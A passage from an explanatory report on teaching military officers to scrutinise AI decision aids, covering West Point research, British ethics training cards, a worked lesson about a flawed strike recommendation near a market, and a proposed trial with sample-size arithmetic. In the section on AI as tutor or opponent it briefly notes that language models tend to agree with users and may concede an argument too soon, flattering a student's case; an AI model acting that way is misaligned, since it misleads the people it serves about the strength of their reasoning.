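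Bell then asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their leaders. Leaders from West Point enforced the law of war more than other leaders, but the differences in how much they stressed values and civilian protection were not statistically significant. Units protected civilians more when their leaders said that doing so was important. This relationship was very strong, but the same veterans described both the leader and the unit, and a veteran who is proud of a unit may rate both highly.

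Bell uses "training" to mean law, ethics and military education together. In an academic article on West Point cadets, Bell attributed the change in their attitudes mainly to the academy's intense socialisation. Additional law teaching did not appear to explain the change. A force that only adds hours of law to an AI course shouldn't expect West Point's results.

### Courses and materials about AI

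The British government has paid for teaching material on the ethics of military AI. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), a team led by David Whetham at King's College London, working with the firm Compass Ethics, won the contract to create a training tool. The tool is a set of online cards, which the Centre for Military Ethics' *Journey tree* arranges as a tree. The trunk contains official AI principles, the roots cover ethical theory, the leaves cover putting the principles into practice, and the fruit are case studies.

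The team had already produced ethics playing cards for soldiers, which exist in 12 languages. Those cards start a discussion with a question and a follow-up. On one card in the Centre for Military Ethics' *Military Deck*, the question is what a soldier should do about an order she thinks is unjust, and the follow-up is whether unjust is the same as unlawful. The AI cards are for the engineers who build the systems. Such experts often have no formal training in ethics, according to King's College London's *Promoting AI ethics principles*. The tool carries a disclaimer that it is not meant for use outside project teams, so an instructor who wants to teach commanders with it has to adapt it.

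West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists human-machine teaming as a core skill for all cadets. The introductory AI course, AI105, is compulsory in the first year, takes about 1,200 cadets annually and now includes drone development, according to the West Point Association of Graduates' *Spring Newsletter 2026* (2026). Kahn and colleagues report that the academy also made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year.

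In 2019, three sections of West Point's philosophy course spent three weeks on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the West Point Association of Graduates' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019). Cadets programmed robots with ethical rules and sent them into mock battles. A reporter for the Center for Public Integrity watched an ethics class in which a robot tank the height of a soda can drove among balloons that represented fighters and civilians, and popped a red balloon that represented an "ISIS fighter".

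The balloons give quick, memorable feedback, but the lesson is about autonomous weapons. An instructor could adapt the lesson to decision aids by having the robot recommend a balloon to a cadet in another room, who sees only the robot's label and must decide whether to pop the balloon.

Officers study for senior staff jobs at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. The U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* reports that 130 students took an elective in April 2026 on building AI agents for their next units. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the college, want every course that trains officers to use AI to also train them not to over-rely on it. They would have students practise planning methods with and without AI. They compare AI to a multiplier because it makes a good officer's work better and a weak officer's work worse.

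### A lesson on a plausible but wrong recommendation

One of the British case studies, the Centre for Military Ethics' *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, is about a system that recommends decisions to commanders. The case study has five questions for developers, with model answers. An instructor could turn it into a 90-minute lesson for eight staff officers by adding an invented recommendation that contains an error.

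Suppose an enemy ammunition convoy will stop at a crossroads beside a market at 14:00. The aid recommends a strike and estimates that three civilians will be nearby. Its explanation is that the number of mobile phones around the market fell from 400 at 10:00 to 12 at noon, so people must have left. The market is actually full. A power cut at 11:30 shut down the nearest phone mast, and the 12 phones are connecting to one further away. The error is plausible because the phone counts are correct and people often leave when fighting comes close. A separate report mentions the power cut, but the instructor hands it over only if someone asks for other reports or asks why the number of phones fell.

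Each officer spends 10 minutes alone writing down whether she would strike, wait or reject the recommendation, and what would change her mind. Groups of four then have 20 minutes to agree on a decision, much as in the Swiss course. The instructor spends the next 40 minutes on the five questions.

1. **What is the AI system for?** The case study's answer is that it gives commanders faster recommendations, frees several staff posts and makes the forward headquarters smaller. A good answer from the class also separates planning a strike from estimating how many people are in a market, which needs its own testing. The best students may notice that the posts it frees could include the person who would have read the report on the power cut.

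2. **Where did you start the ethical risk assessment?** Developers begin with a library of similar systems, ask what, why, who, where and how, and list everyone the system could affect. An officer with 20 minutes can at least make the list. It should include the traders and shoppers, and also her own troops, who will face the ammunition if it gets through. A weak answer starts with the aid's confidence score.

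3. **What did you find out?** The case study imagines an urgent strike based on flawed data that kills many civilians and still fails to achieve its aim. A good answer separates what the staff know from what the aid has inferred. They know that the phones have vanished but not that the people have. The officer should then name an observation that would settle it, such as a drone picture of the market. If nobody has asked for the report on the power cut, the instructor reveals it now.

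4. **What did you do about it?** The case study recommends that the system show its uncertainties, explain its reasoning, offer alternatives and require more checks before a dangerous strike. For the commander, a good answer might be to wait for the drone, or to hit the convoy on an empty stretch of road. It should also admit what waiting could cost. "Keep a human in the loop" is a poor answer because there was already a human in the loop.

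5. **What did you do to manage the risks in the longer term?** The model answer is independent assessment and continuous auditing in realistic scenarios. A staff should also warn other units that day about phone counts during power cuts, and ask the developers to display which masts are working. It is easy to forget the earlier strikes that relied on phone counts, which somebody should now review.

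The fourth question also concerns blame. According to the Centre for Military Ethics, developers are responsible for the system's accuracy, the armed forces for training and guidelines, and commanders remain ultimately accountable for their actions. The instructor should then present a harder version of the case, in which the commander asked for every report about the area, but the one about the power cut had not arrived and no drone was available. She would still have to explain her decision, but it would be much harder to blame her for not knowing about the mast. If the class gives the same answer in both versions, it is treating accountability and blame as the same thing.

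In the last 20 minutes, the group gets a second recommendation that looks much like the first. This time people have left, and a drone picture confirms it for anyone who asks. If neither recommendation were correct, the officers would learn that they should always refuse. The instructor should mark their reasons separately from their decisions. An officer who rejected the first strike because "machines can't be trusted" was right by luck, and she will probably let the second convoy through.

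### Technical literacy, law or character

Courses are short, so their designers have to choose what comes first. The staff college's elective puts technical skill first. Bell recommends longer, more intensive training in law and combat ethics, and more involvement from legal advisers. Ringquist and Thompson put practical wisdom first, and value AI literacy because it helps officers recognise when to rely on their own judgement.

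The market case supports each of these views. An officer needs some technical knowledge to understand that a count of phones is not a count of people. She needs to know that the law requires her to verify the target if she can, and she needs the character to delay the strike when her superiors are impatient. If she lacks any of these, the strike may go ahead.

What to teach first therefore depends on the students. A colonel has had decades of law and leadership training but may never have learned how data become unreliable, so a few hours on that would probably help her most. She doesn't need to build an AI agent, but general knowledge of AI may not be enough, since people who knew more about AI in the West Point experiment were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Studying cases with specific errors seems more promising. A lieutenant may know a good deal about software but has never had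 to tell a superior to wait, so her time is better spent practising that.

The argument for putting character first has a practical weakness because nobody knows how to build character in a short course. The studies from Iraq and of American veterans both suggest that leaders' behaviour matters, but a school has little control over what happens in a student's next unit.

### AI as tutor or opponent

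Instructors can also use AI for part of the teaching. Cadets at West Point worked with the company Perceptronics Solutions on training software that presents scenarios with autonomous weapons and gives tactical decisions an ethical score. Students get quick feedback, which moral practice usually lacks, and can repeat the training as often as they like.

Students may learn to do whatever scores well. Somebody also has to decide what earns points, and scoring by results would be unfair in the market case, because it would favour an officer who refused to strike and was right only by luck over one who asked every sensible question, got no useful answer and struck. A score also gives the student a machine's verdict, when the lesson is meant to make her less dependent on such verdicts.

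A language model would be more useful as an opponent. Before class, it could argue for the strike while the student argues against it, and she could try out a weak argument without embarrassing herself in front of a superior. Because language models tend to agree with their users, it might concede too soon and make her think her case was stronger than it was. The instructor should tell the model to hold its position, and should read a few of the exchanges afterwards. Students who let the model write their reasons lose the practice the exercise is meant to provide.

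Virtual reality could bring some of the pressure of field training into a classroom at lower cost. Thompson and colleagues are building an immersive system that records trainees' moral decisions, behaviour and physical stress. They cite early evidence that such training may improve moral awareness, but say it is still uncertain whether the effects last or carry over to operations.

### Testing whether AI ethics teaching changes decisions

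No published trial appears to measure officers' decisions after ethics teaching about AI, although armed forces may have run unpublished ones. The West Point experiment measured decisions but did not assign anyone to a course. Even for scenario-based ethics training that does not involve AI, Thompson and colleagues call the effect on decisions under-researched and describe the Iraq study as a notable exception.

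A college could test the market lesson in a simple trial, randomly assigning some seminar groups to it and others to an ordinary ethics class of the same length. Three months later, all the students would take part in a planning exercise that they believed was about something else. One AI recommendation would rest on flawed data about civilians, but the flaw would differ from the one in the lesson. Observers who didn't know which class each student had taken would record who asked for a check, who spoke up, who approved the strike and how often students rejected sound recommendations.

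Suppose 30% of the students from the ordinary class would question the flawed recommendation, and the lesson raised this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 93 students in each arm if every student responded independently. Students in the same seminar influence one another, however. With 12 in a seminar and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their responses, the number needed is multiplied by

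1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1,

which gives about 195 students in each arm, or 17 seminars. The staff college's elective, with 130 students, is too small for this. West Point's first-year AI course is large enough to run the trial with a third of a single year's cadets.
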